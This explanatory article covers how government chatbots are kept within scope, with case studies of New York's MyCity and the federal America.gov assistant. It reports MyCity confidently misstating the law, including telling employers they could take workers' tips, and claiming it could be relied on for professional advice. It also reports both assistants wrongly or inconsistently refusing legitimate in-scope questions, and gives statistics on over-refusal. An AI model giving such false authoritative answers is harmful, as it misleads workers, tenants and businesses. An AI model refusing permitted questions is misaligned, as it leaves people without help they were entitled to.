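# Failures of government chatbots and what they show about keeping an AI assistant within its scope

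## What does it mean to keep a government assistant within its scope?

A government assistant is a program that answers the public's questions in conversation on a government's behalf. People ask these programs about tax, student loans, immigration status, childcare and business rules, usually through a chat window on an official website or app. The idea predates the current wave of AI, and Singapore's government conceived its chatbot, Ask Jamie, in 2014. According to *Redesigning Automated Legal Guidance*, an essay in The Regulatory Review by the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, several US federal agencies were using automated tools by 2022 to answer tens of millions of questions about the law each year.

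An assistant's scope is the set of limits its operator intends it to stay within: the subjects it may cover, the sources it may use, the kind of help it may give, and what its government office may properly say. When officials wrote every answer themselves, they could check those limits as they wrote, but language models compose answers that nobody has approved. New York City's MyCity chatbot, for example, told businesses to break the law.

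### Scripted chatbots and language models

A scripted chatbot picks from answers written in advance. Some are decision trees, such as the Interactive Tax Assistant of the IRS, the US tax agency. The user clicks through a series of questions, often yes-or-no ones, until they reach an answer. Others, such as Ask Jamie, let the user type freely, sort the question into a category and display the text stored for that category. According to GovTech (2019), the Singapore agency behind Ask Jamie, it looked for keywords, gave standard answers to common enquiries and passed harder ones to staff. GovTech advised citizens not to confuse it by including "an essay of background information" in their questions.

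Sorting can go badly wrong. In October 2021, someone told the version of Ask Jamie on the health ministry's website that their daughter had tested positive for Covid, and asked what to do. The chatbot replied with advice on condoms and abstinence during a partner's pregnancy. When asked where to get a Covid test, it replied with information about the polio vaccine. Malay Mail (2021) reported that the ministry then switched the chatbot off. Each reply was presumably a sound answer to some other question, and the software had matched it to the wrong one.

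Errors can also come from the stored text. Blank and Osofsky studied federal tools for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a body that advises agencies on procedure, and found answers that left out exceptions or made unsettled law look clear. They explain in *Automating Federal Agencies* that the Interactive Tax Assistant sometimes allowed a deduction the taxpayer could not take, and sometimes denied one the taxpayer could take. Users must answer yes or no to questions such as whether an expense is necessary for a business, even though the law on such questions is often uncertain.

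Still, a scripted chatbot has a finite number of responses, so a person can read them all. ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) recommends that agencies publish the full set of questions and programmed responses.

An assistant built on a language model has no fixed set of answers to publish. The model, a program trained on a vast quantity of text, composes each reply afresh. It will attempt almost any question in almost any wording, which avoids most of the problems with keywords, but users may read official-looking sentences that no official has ever seen. The model can state something false as confidently as something true, an error usually called "hallucination", and it can respond on any subject in its training text that a user raises. The Government Digital Service, which runs the British government's website GOV.UK, saw a few hallucinations in the first pilot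 of its assistant, GOV.UK Chat. Its *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that most came in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

### The path of one question

A common way to tie a model to official material is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds relevant documents and the model then writes an answer from them. The British government has published enough about its assistant to trace a question through it. *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in October 2025, gives the example "How do I apply for a UTR?" A UTR is a number the tax office uses to identify a taxpayer. With details added from the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the steps are roughly as follows.

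1. Software scans the question for personal data, such as an email address or a sixteen-digit card number, and rejects the question if it finds any. A guardrail (a separate check that can block a question before the model answers, or an answer before the user sees it) also stops inappropriate questions.
2. A question router sorts the question by type and decides how, or whether, the system will answer it. A greeting, a request for advice and a genuine question about guidance each get a different treatment. The UTR question goes on to the search.
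3. The system turns the question into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for passages of guidance whose numbers are similar. In October 2025 the store held about 100,000 pages, cut into some 700,000 passages. The team had already filtered out documents likely to contain personal data. A further ranking step favours current and authoritative pages.
4. The model receives the passages, the question and the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions to the model and which users normally do not see. These instructions tell it to write only from the guidance supplied, to cite what it uses, and to give a partial answer where the guidance covers only part of the question.
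5. A language model rereads the draft for advice, tone and quality. If the draft fails, the user never sees it.
6. The user gets the answer, with links to the pages behind it.

The team calls success at step 4 groundedness, the degree to which the retrieved documents support everything in an answer. A grounded answer can still be wrong if it faithfully summarizes an outdated page. Even with retrieval, the model retains what it learned in training, and only an instruction directs it to leave that aside. When a reader asked how the first pilot kept to official content, Matthew Gregory, Government Digital Service's lead data scientist, replied that prompting had made the system rely "mainly" on the retrieved pages.

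### Four sides of scope

The most basic limit on a government assistant's scope is its subject matter. If someone asks GOV.UK Chat who will win the World Cup, it declines and invites another question, according to the British consumer organisation Which?. Researchers at Singapore's government technology agency and the National University of Singapore define a question as off-topic if it is irrelevant to the domain or scope specified in the system prompt (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024, *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*). A health-policy assistant that writes computer code on request is outside its scope, even if the code is good.

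Scope covers the source of an answer as well as its subject. If a person asks for this year's tax-free allowance and the model supplies a figure from memory, the subject is within scope and the figure may be right, but the answer has not come from the source the service promised. The British government promises on its page for users, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), that answers are drawn only from GOV.UK guidance, while warning that AI tools can confidently give false information.

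Scope also covers the kind of help an assistant gives. A person who asks "Should I appeal?" wants a recommendation, even though the subject is official and official pages may describe the appeal process in full. In its launch statement, Government Digital Service (2026) listed among GOV.UK Chat's safeguards that it "does not attempt to provide advice".

The remaining side of scope is official voice, which concerns what a particular office may properly say. Evrópuvefur, a state-funded but independent service at the University of Iceland, prepared an assistant for the months before the referendum of 29 August 2026 on resuming talks to join the European Union. Such a service can explain that the vote decides only whether talks restart. If it told people how to vote, it would no longer be the even-handed source that its remit requires, even if it had good documents on both sides of the argument.

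### Information, advice and decision

The kind of help is probably the hardest of the four to police, because the same facts can support three different kinds of statement. "The limit is £35,000" is information, "You should apply" is advice, and "You are entitled" is a decision, or sounds like one, and normally only the authority in charge of the benefit can make it.

Human officials have long had to distinguish between giving information and giving advice. Illinois Courts, in a desk card for court staff, defines legal information as neutral, general facts about the law and legal process, and legal advice as guidance on a person's rights and obligations "in light of their unique facts and circumstances". The card's test is "should versus could". Staff may not tell someone how to serve papers on an opponent, but they may explain the three approved methods that person can choose from. Arkansas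 Judiciary's *Giving Legal Advice Versus Providing Legal Information* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants to move a hearing. A clerk may explain how to file the request. A clerk who suggests mentioning a work shift that nobody else can cover, and adds that the judge will probably agree, has given advice and predicted a decision that belongs to the judge.

An assistant can cross this line in a single sentence. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that explains tax to people on low incomes, tried everyday questions on GOV.UK Chat in May 2026. One mentioned a pension of £33,000 and asked whether the person had to return their heating payment. The assistant said they did not. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) points out that the charge depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so someone with a little income besides the pension might well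 have to repay. The reply also suggested checking and linked to the right page, but it opened by deciding one person's case without knowing their total taxable income.

Under the Illinois definition, an assistant gives advice whenever it applies a rule to the facts a person has typed in, which is also most of what people want from it. The British record describes GOV.UK Chat as giving "personalised answers" but also as only summarising guidance, and it is not obvious that one reply can do both. ACUS warned in 2022, when most such tools were still scripted, that people who enter their own circumstances may assume the answer has taken all of them into account.

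### The possible outcomes, and why they trade off

Once the operator has settled the scope, each question can end in one of five ways.

| The question is | The assistant | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | answers rightly | Right answer | It gives the steps for getting a UTR |
| In scope | answers wrongly | Wrong answer | It rules out capital gains tax on a house given to a sister, as happened in LITRG's test |
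| In scope | declines | False refusal | It turns away the person who asked about a UTR |
| Out of scope | answers | False acceptance | It predicts the World Cup winner |
| Out of scope | declines | Correct refusal | It declines to predict the winner |

A false acceptance counts as an error even when the answer is true. The answer rate is the share of in-scope questions that receive an answer. It includes both right and wrong answers, so a service can raise it by guessing more.

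Reducing one of these errors tends to increase another, because any check on whether to answer relies on an estimate. The guardrail that Chua and colleagues built takes the system prompt and the question and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the question is to be off-topic. The operator chooses the threshold above which the assistant refuses. When the scores of off-topic and legitimate questions overlap, no threshold separates them perfectly, and lowering it to block more off-topic questions also blocks more legitimate ones.

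*Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) measures a similar trade-off. Search tools return their best-matching passages even when the collection holds no answer, so the model cannot easily tell when the answer is missing. The researchers deleted the relevant articles from a large Wikipedia collection, so they knew exactly which questions had become unanswerable, and then tested detectors. One detector, set to wrongly refuse at most 5% of answerable questions, caught 26% of the unanswerable ones in one question set and 39% in another. When that limit was raised to 10%, it caught 46% and 61%. A much stricter check caught 61% and 71%, but it also refused 28% and 36% of the answerable questions.

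Those rates look worse given how many questions of each type arrive. Suppose a service receives 1,000 questions and its guidance lacks an answer to 50 of them. At the better of the 10% figures, the detector stops about 30 of those 50 but also turns away up to 95 people whom the guidance could have helped. Turning away that many people may be reasonable if a wrong answer could leave someone without a visa, but unreasonable if the question is about library hours.

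Limits on sources produce the same tension. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested Evrópuvefur's assistant before the service launched. The assistant answered 287 questions twice, once from the service's own vetted archive and once from the open web. Reviewers judged that the archive version addressed the question 48.5% of the time, and when it didn't, it usually said that the material was missing. The web version addressed the question 91.5% of the time, but in 35% of its reviewed answers a reviewer flagged at least one cited source, mostly as untrustworthy. Many of the archive's gaps were due to its age, since its material dated from 2011 to 2013. When the archive did cover a question, the answers were about as accurate as those from the web, so Einarsson and colleagues would rather expand the archive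 than relax the requirement that the model rely on it.

The trade-off between accepting suitable questions and refusing unsuitable ones depends on the detector, model and set of documents, and a better one can improve both at once. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) set up models as single-purpose assistants and sent them both suitable questions and plainly unrelated exam questions. Llama-3.3 70B accepted 99.6% of the suitable questions but refused only 69.7% of the unrelated ones. Mistral 24B refused 99.9% of the unrelated questions but accepted only 73.1% of the suitable ones. Qwen-3 235B scored above 99% on both. These were easy cases, though, because a capable model can distinguish a question about football from one about tax. The heating-payment question is harder because it is within the assistant's scope, and only one way of answering it is not.

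When it has to choose, the Government Digital Service prefers a partial answer, or none, to a misleading one. That seems right for most official business, but people who get no answer may call a helpline instead. The British government hopes the assistant will relieve these helplines, which take more than 100,000 calls a day.

### Why official advice is different

Much of the above also applies to a shop's chatbot, which can cost a customer money by misstating the returns policy. But people come to a government assistant with more trust. The Government Digital Service found that some users in the first GOV.UK Chat pilot played down or dismissed the risk of error because of the credibility of the GOV.UK name.

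The office that explains a rule may also enforce it. A taxpayer who makes a mistake by following the IRS's own tool may owe the unpaid tax and, as Blank and Osofsky point out, a penalty for taking the position the tool recommended. When they interviewed the federal officials responsible for such tools, the officials expressed little concern about this, partly because they thought the tools provided only "information".

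## Why did New York City's chatbot tell businesses to break the law?

The MyCity chatbot could draw on more than 2,000 official web pages, but it still told employers that they could keep their workers' tips. A language model wrote its answers, and nothing reliably stopped the model from stating conclusions that the official pages did not support. Outsiders know little about how the software chose its material, but the chatbot's answers, the city's defence of them and a later audit give a fairly good idea of what went wrong.

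### A promise of trusted information

Mayor Eric Adams launched the chatbot as a pilot on 16 October 2023, on a new website for business owners, though the city's auditors date the launch to September. The chatbot was part of MyCity, his project to gather the city's services into one portal. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, the New York City Mayor's Office (2023) promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages" on topics that included complying with regulations and avoiding fines. So from the first day, the chatbot's scope included questions about what the law allows a business to do.

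The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service. The city's technology office later told auditors that the source material consisted of guides to opening and running different kinds of small business, information on local taxes, registration and licences, and an introduction to training and other city support. The New York City Comptroller (2025), the city's elected financial watchdog, published the office's reply. Less is known about the model. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told the city council that Microsoft had called the training data "proprietary to the vendor" and that the city's main contract with Microsoft was not on the public record (Brennan (2024), in *Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City's Public AI Infrastructure Projects*).

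The chatbot's page described it as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information". A small note added that it "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The page also suggested checking answers against the links provided, but many answers had none.

City officials had known the risks of a chatbot giving wrong information. At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, who ran the Department of Small Business Services, brought up Air Canada, whose chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds, which led to a legal dispute. "That can't happen to government," Kim said. He believed the city's chatbot had already earned the public's trust.

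### What the reporters found

On 29 March 2024 The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, published *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*. Its reporters had asked the chatbot questions that a shopkeeper, employer or landlord might ask, and compared the replies with the law. Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at the legal-aid organisation Legal Services NYC, then tested the chatbot and found more false answers about housing.

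Other journalists tried the chatbot over the following week. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, reported more errors for the Associated Press, as did Shibu (2024), in *New York City's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong*, for the magazine Entrepreneur. The blog Boing Boing (2024) compared the answer about tips with the state's labor law, and Quartz reported that the ban on turning away tenants with rental assistance dates to 2008.

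| Question | The chatbot's answer | The law | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No. State labor law forbids it. | Boing Boing |
| May a restaurant or shop refuse cash? | Yes | No. Stores have had to accept cash since November 2020. | The Markup, Shibu |
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, with a narrow exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. | The Markup, Quartz |
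| May a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days. | The Markup |
| Is there any limit on residential rent? | No | Yes, for the city's many rent-stabilized homes. | The Markup |
| Are there rules on telling staff about schedule changes? | No | Yes. | The Markup |
| May a funeral business conceal its prices? | Yes | No. The Federal Trade Commission has outlawed it. | The Markup |
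| May an employer fire a worker for complaining of sexual harassment? | Yes | No. Brennan cites the state's Human Rights Law. | Offenhartz, Brennan |
| What is the minimum wage? | $15 an hour | $16 an hour at the time. | Shibu |
| Must a shop post prices that include any credit card surcharge? | No | Yes, since February 2024. | Shibu |

The chatbot also told Offenhartz that businesses could put out their trash in black bags and did not have to compost, which contradicted two of the city's waste campaigns. When he asked whether a restaurant could serve cheese that a rodent had nibbled, it said yes, and recommended assessing the damage and informing the customers.

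Several of the wrong answers deny that a rule exists. One answer was that "there are no regulations in New York City that require businesses to accept cash". Official pages state rules, but very few say that there is no rule on a subject, so a careful official who searched and found nothing would report only that. The chatbot seems to have treated the absence of a rule in its material as proof that no rule existed.

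That would explain the housing answers especially well. A landlord runs a business, so housing questions were arguably in scope, but guides to starting a small business may contain little about renting to tenants. If its material did not cover vouchers or lockouts, the chatbot should have said so.

The answers also varied. The chatbot once correctly told a Markup reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers. Ten Markup staff members then asked the same question, and all ten got the wrong answer. A tester who asked only once and happened to get the right answer would have marked that question as passed. The Markup found similar errors when it asked in other languages.

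### A correct rule and a false conclusion

Most of the chatbot's answer about tips was accurate. Someone asked, "Can I take a cut of my worker's tips?" Boing Boing reproduced the reply:

1. It opened with the verdict that the employer could take a cut.
2. It named a source, the city's information on "Payroll and Tip Reporting".
3. It gave a rule from that source. Employees who receive $20 or more a month in tips must report all of them to their employer, and the employer must report them in turn. This is correct.
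4. It concluded that the employer was "therefore" allowed to keep "a portion of your worker's tips".
5. It referred the reader to the city's page on the subject.

The "therefore" is wrong because the reporting rule only requires workers to tell their employer what tips they received so that the tips can be taxed. It gives the employer no claim to the money. If anything, it suggests that the tips belong to the workers, who report them as their own income. Section 196-d of the state's Labor Law, which does address whether employers can take tips, prohibits them from "demanding or accepting, directly or indirectly," any tip left for an employee.

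As The Markup noted, employers can sometimes count tips toward the minimum wage. A hasty reader might mistake this for permission to take tips, but the rule reduces the wage the employer owes, and the worker still gets the tip. The chatbot did not mention this rule.

In retrieval-system terms, the third step was grounded and the fourth was not. The whole answer would have passed checks that the source was official and that the link worked. A user who followed the city's advice and opened the link would have found a real city page on tip reporting, with nothing about whether employers may take tips. To catch the error, that user would have had to suspect that another law applied and look for it.

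Limiting the chatbot to official sources was not enough, even when it used one and reported it correctly. The limit controlled what material went into the answer but not what the model inferred from it. It is unclear whether any of the 2,000 pages stated the ban on taking tips. If one did, the software failed to find it or use it. Otherwise, the chatbot had no basis for saying whether taking tips was legal.

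### Adams's case for leaving it running

At a press conference on 2 April 2024, Adams conceded that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" and said it would stay online while the city fixed it. He argued that new technology only improves in use, and that the city had to try it in "the real environment to iron out the kinks". His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an online map service that had also started badly.

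This position had some basis, since no test team can predict everything the public will ask. A Microsoft vice president had made the same argument in 2023 about the company's Bing chatbot. Kim pointed out that the city's chatbot was available around the clock and had no hold times. In a statement to Engadget (2024), the technology office said that it had marked the product as a pilot and told users to double-check the answers, and that the chatbot had already given "thousands of people" timely and accurate answers.

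The critics were not persuaded. Black said the chatbot was misinforming people about the fundamentals of housing policy, and that the city should take it down if it could not run it responsibly and accurately. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, called Adams's approach "reckless and irresponsible". Jevin West, a professor at the University of Washington, warned that people trust government more than they trust other sources and could get into trouble by acting on what it tells them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University thought a city that replaces a person with a chatbot loses accountability and gains nothing in return.

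Los Angeles took a more cautious approach. Its chief information officer told Offenhartz that the city closely curated the content behind its chatbots and did not use large language models. In New York, Andrew Rigie, who heads the city's restaurant and bar association, had contributed a glowing quotation to the launch announcement. He now said that a business owner had alerted him to errors, that he had seen some himself, and that the chatbot could be "a massive liability".

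Adams's argument holds only if users find the errors and little harm is done in the process. Neither seems true here. A driver with bad directions soon notices, but nothing alerts an employer who reads that he may keep the tips, and he has little reason to fill in a feedback form. The waiter, who never saw the conversation, loses the money. In the cases above, most of the people who caught the errors knew the law or looked it up. They found the errors by asking ordinary questions about cash, tips and rent, which the city could have asked before launch.

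The Markup reported in *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* that the city had changed the page to show a more prominent notice. The notice described the chatbot as "a beta product" that might give "inaccurate or incomplete" responses, and told people not to treat them as legal or professional advice. When the reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it replied, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice."

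The chatbot's answers were also changing, though not always for the better. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord failed to make repairs, and the chatbot said no. When The Markup asked the same question twice in the same words, it received two very different replies, one of which added that the chatbot was "not a lawyer". Shibu found that by the end of that week the city had corrected some of the answers in The Markup's story, but the chatbot still said that stores could go cashless.

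### From wrong answers to refusals

Over the next two years, administrators improved some of the chatbot's answers but also appeared to limit the kinds of questions it would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By January 2026 its page told visitors to "ask an NYC government question only" and required them to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it. During the same period, the city expanded the topics it covered. Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, previewed an expansion in an interview with City & State (2025), a magazine about New York politics. In March 2025 his office added material from 311, the city's general enquiry service, on matters such as parking and garbage collection.

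The best evidence on how the chatbot performed after that is the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report* (2025) on the MyCity system. It mainly covered the management of MyCity as a whole, but the auditors also tested the chatbot with ordinary enquiries, the questions that had produced the bad answers reported in the press, inappropriate content and languages other than English.

By the summer of 2025, the chatbot was refusing questions it was built to answer. The city's reports for July and August show that it responded to questions about trash collection, business licences and cash assistance by apologising and saying its knowledge was "currently limited to New York City government topics". In one set of 48 questions it should have answered, it failed on 23. It could not say who the mayor was or how to apply for childcare.

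Small changes in wording could decide whether a person got help. The auditors asked about a "summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" and got nothing useful. When they changed the end to "5 year old kid", they got a detailed answer. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also affected the response. The auditors worried that this would disadvantage people with learning disabilities or people who speak English as a second language. Answers could also vary when the wording stayed the same. The chatbot refused to answer a question about where a restaurant could leave its trash, then answered it in detail when the auditors repeated it.

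These are false refusals, as one would expect from a topic check that reacts to a question's wording. However, the audit does not establish that the restrictions added after 2024 caused them. The auditors say they tested the answers reported in the press, but their published findings give no results for tips, cash or vouchers. It is therefore unknown whether the city ever fixed those answers for good.

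The auditors recommended structured testing to probe the chatbot for flaws. The technology office rejected this, saying it already did such testing and also reviewed responses every week. As evidence of the testing, it supplied a one-page summary from 2023, which the auditors found had too little detail to show whether anyone had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. Officials also told the auditors there were no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing. That weakens Adams's defence considerably, since a pilot is supposed to lead to a decision about whether the chatbot works.

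### How often was it wrong?

Nobody has published a reliable error rate for the chatbot. The reporters chose questions to probe it, so their results cannot be used to estimate one, and the auditors say the same of their own tests. The technology office reasonably objected that isolated examples do not describe overall performance.

Its own figures are not much more helpful. It told the auditors that the chatbot was consistently over 95% accurate, with "nearly zero hallucinations", a term it defined to include answers from outside the approved material. But it had divided by the number of prompts "recorded", which was smaller than the number of questions asked. Using all the questions asked, the New York City Comptroller put accuracy in August 2025 at between 84.8% and 92.7%. The weekly reports behind these numbers recorded no inconsistent responses that month, though the auditors had found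 such responses easily.

Users asked a little over 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, or about 1,100 a month. At the auditors' rates, roughly 80 to 170 questions a month did not get an accurate answer. The published figures do not separate dangerous answers from useless ones, so they don't show how many answers misstated the law.

The two sides also disagreed about user ratings. The auditors reported that 71% of feedback was negative, while the technology office put negative feedback at about 2.25%. Both figures probably describe the same 50 people. Seventy users rated an answer in those two months and 50 of them disliked it, which is 71% of those who gave ratings and a little over 2% of all questions. Using the lower figure means assuming that everyone who gave no rating was satisfied, while the higher one comes from a small group who may have been unusually annoyed. Neither figure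 measures accuracy, since an employer wrongly told that he may keep his workers' tips might well give the answer a thumbs up.

The total number of users is also unknown. Fraser told the city council in September 2024 that his office tracked how many people the chatbot served, but he gave no number in the exchange transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024). The city's "thousands of people" is vague, and the two months of question counts cannot be extrapolated to the whole period.

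No one knows whether the answers did harm, either. None of the reporting identifies a worker who lost tips or a tenant turned away by a landlord because of the chatbot, and The Markup wrote that it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on the false information. Such a case would be hard to find because the worker or tenant would have no reason to connect the loss with a chatbot, and the city's stated policy was to delete data within 30 days, except for the questions it reviewed to improve answers.

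### What it cost, and how it ended

Zohran Mamdani succeeded Adams on 1 January 2026. At a press conference on 28 January about a $12 billion budget gap, reporters pressed him for examples of savings. He named the chatbot, which he called "functionally unusable", and said it had been costing "around half a million dollars". The full exchange is in *Mayor Mamdani Details "Adams Budget Crisis"* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026). His spokesperson said a member of his transition team had seen the coverage in The Markup and its partner THE CITY and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving.

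The published cost figures cover different things. Mamdani did not say whether his half a million dollars was a yearly cost or a total. The figure of about $600,000, which Shibu takes from ABC, is for building the chatbot's foundations. It may not include upkeep, for which the city used its own staff and paid for software licences. The New York City Comptroller's audit gives a figure of more than $100 million, but that covers all of MyCity up to October 2025, including the childcare portal. On either of the lower figures, closing the chatbot did almost nothing for the budget. Half a million dollars is about one part in 24,000 of the budget gap, and Mamdani himself said the saving could not close it.

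By 4 February 2026 the chatbot was gone. A notice on its page said that the "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to the city's main website. A 2025 law required the city to create an office by June 2026 to assess the algorithms its agencies use and handle public complaints about them. In July, City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of the office.

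## What happened when America.gov answered political questions?

President Donald Trump launched America.gov, a federal assistant, on 29 September 2026. The answers that caused trouble contradicted the president but mostly matched the government's own records, whereas New York's chatbot caused trouble with false answers. Within hours, America.gov was declining questions it had just answered. Over the next day it switched between answering and declining, sometimes giving two users opposite responses to the same question, and the government did not explain why.

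### A chat box for the whole federal government

The National Design Studio, a White House team, built America.gov. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings, purchasing and technology for other federal agencies, runs it. The assistant uses two language models, Google's Gemini and Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Joe Gebbia, the Airbnb co-founder who is now the US chief design officer, confirmed this to CNBC, according to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026).

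America.gov's assistant draws on about 29,000 government websites, according to Stan. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports more than 29,000 official sources, which might include single pages or databases. People can type or speak a question, or upload a PDF, and ask about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility. Each answer links to the official pages it draws on. At launch, the assistant could not file forms or renew documents.

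The home page invited visitors to "ask anything" and offered simple answers from official government sources. Relying on those sources put almost no limit on the subject of a question, because federal websites cover grocery prices, climate science, vaccines and the results of presidential elections, whereas MyCity's 2,000 pages were about running a business. Visitors could reasonably expect a reply on any of these topics. Trump encouraged that expectation at the launch by saying that anyone who had used Grok, Gemini or ChatGPT would understand the site instantly.

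### Answers, refusals and answers again

Reporters immediately asked the assistant about subjects on which Trump disputes the record. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, includes some of the replies. On the 2020 election, the assistant answered that official federal sources "do not show that widespread fraud changed" the outcome. It attributed recent warming largely to greenhouse gases from human activity. When the reporters asked about Trump running again in 2028, it said, "I am not giving legal advice," but cited the 22nd Amendment, which limits a person to winning two presidential elections, and noted that he had won in 2016 and 2024.

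America.gov was more careful here than MyCity had been, and reported only what federal sources do and do not show. On the question of a third term, it gave the rule and the facts and left the conclusion to the reader. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in an early assessment that the answers generally rested on government records, even when those records contradicted the administration, as quoted in an AFP report in The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

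Official sources do not always settle a question. In one reply, the assistant called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, which Trump has ordered officials to rebrand as the Department of War. Stan's summary of the executive order behind America.gov uses the new name. An assistant that draws on official documents could presumably find either name.

*Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) compared the assistant's answers with claims from the president's recent speeches. Trump had said that grocery prices were far lower than under his predecessor, Joe Biden. The assistant, citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics, replied that prices had not fallen sharply since January 2025. Trump had also said that Americans pay the lowest prices in the world for prescription drugs, and the assistant answered that official US data do not show this.

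ABC News was carrying the Associated Press's story, *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), by noon Eastern time on launch day. The assistant's first refusals came while Trump was still speaking at the event. Lotz (2026) followed the changes for Axios in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*. Marc Elias, a Democratic election lawyer, published his own exchanges with the assistant in Democracy Docket's *Even Trump's AI won't back his election lies*. The sequence below comes from these three accounts.

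| Time (US Eastern) | Question | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Sept, morning | Have grocery prices come down? | Answered: not sharply | Legum |
| 29 Sept, during the launch event | What happened in the 2020 election? | Answered, then refused as one of the "political questions" | Weissert |
| 29 Sept, after the first refusal | Has Trump been impeached, or convicted of felonies? | Refused in the same way | Weissert |
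| 29 Sept, afternoon | Grocery prices again | Refused | Legum |
| 29 Sept, afternoon | Trump's claims about voting | Answered | Democracy Docket |
| 29 Sept, evening | Other claims by Trump | Answered | Legum |
| 30 Sept, about 9:15 am | Who won in 2020? What happened on January 6? Where was Barack Obama born? | All refused | Lotz |
| 30 Sept, no time given | Who won in 2020? (asked from Arkansas) | Answered: Biden, by 306 electoral votes to 232 | Lotz |
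| 30 Sept, no time given | Was there widespread fraud in 2020? | Refused, after an answer the day before | The Straits Times |
| 30 Sept, no time given | Did Biden preside over the worst inflation ever? | Answered: no | The Straits Times |
| 30 Sept, about 4:45 pm | The three questions from 9:15 am | All answered | Lotz |

The refusal that Lotz received on Wednesday morning is inconsistent. The assistant wrote that it only answered questions about "U.S. government services and official information" and did not provide "political commentary, including election results". But the count of electoral votes is official information. One of the questions it declined was what official government documents record about 6 January 2021, the day a mob attacked the Capitol.

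An assistant that both answers and refuses the same question has made an error whatever its intended scope. When America.gov was asked about election results, its refusals were false refusals if the topic was in scope, and its answers were false acceptances if it was not.

Fortune stated in its headline that the White House had made the chatbot stop answering, and Legum called the chatbot "censored" in a subheading, but neither article shows that anyone changed it. AFP said it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings.

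### What could have caused the refusals?

Technical experts gave Axios several explanations. Lotz concluded that nobody could tell which were right without details of how the site was set up. The GSA did not immediately answer Axios's request for information about its guardrails.

The simplest explanation is that someone changed the instructions. An operator can rewrite a system prompt or tighten a guardrail in minutes, without retraining the model. The timing fits, since the refusals began just as the president's event was drawing attention to the site. Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026) reports that on the same day, the White House told CNN's fact-checker, Daniel Dale, that the assistant would be "updated".

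But a single change cannot explain what followed. Answers came back that evening, disappeared for some users by the next morning, and had returned for Lotz by late afternoon. The team would have had to change its mind more than once, or release a change to only some of its servers. Both are plausible in the first days of a new service. Dated copies of the system prompt and guardrail settings would settle the question. The assistant told Axios that it could not "share or reconstruct internal instructions", and any description it generated might not match the actual instructions.

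David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal Office of Personnel Management, suggested to Axios that the cause might be benign. A politically charged factual question may be close to the limit of what the model treats as "too political", so the model could answer or refuse "purely probabilistically". Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so they can refuse a question one minute and answer it the next.

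Lotz got three refusals in the morning and three answers in the afternoon, whereas chance alone should produce a mixture at every hour. If each reply were an independent coin toss, a split that clean, in either order, would occur about one time in 32. This is only weak evidence against chance, because replies within one conversation influence each other and journalists tend to write about striking runs. A better test would put one question to the assistant several hundred times within a few minutes, each time in a new conversation, and repeat this through the day. Chance would give a similar mixture in every batch, while a change of instructions would cause a sudden shift between batches.

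Nesting also pointed to the use of two models, Gemini and Grok. They may differ in which questions they treat as political, in which case a user's answer would depend on which model received the question. A log of which model wrote each reply would show whether this happened. Outsiders could put the same questions to Gemini and Grok directly, but the comparison would be rough without America.gov's instructions and search results.

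The site discloses that it may cache some answers for up to two hours, which means storing a reply and reusing it when someone else asks the same thing. Caching cannot cause the first refusal, because it only stores replies that have already been produced. It could, however, repeat one chance refusal to everyone who asks the same question in the next two hours, making the refusal look like policy. It could also keep old answers in circulation after the assistant's instructions change, so that some users get replies produced under the old instructions while others get replies produced under the new ones. Cached replies would match word for word and then expire, so a tester could check for caching by recording exact texts and times.

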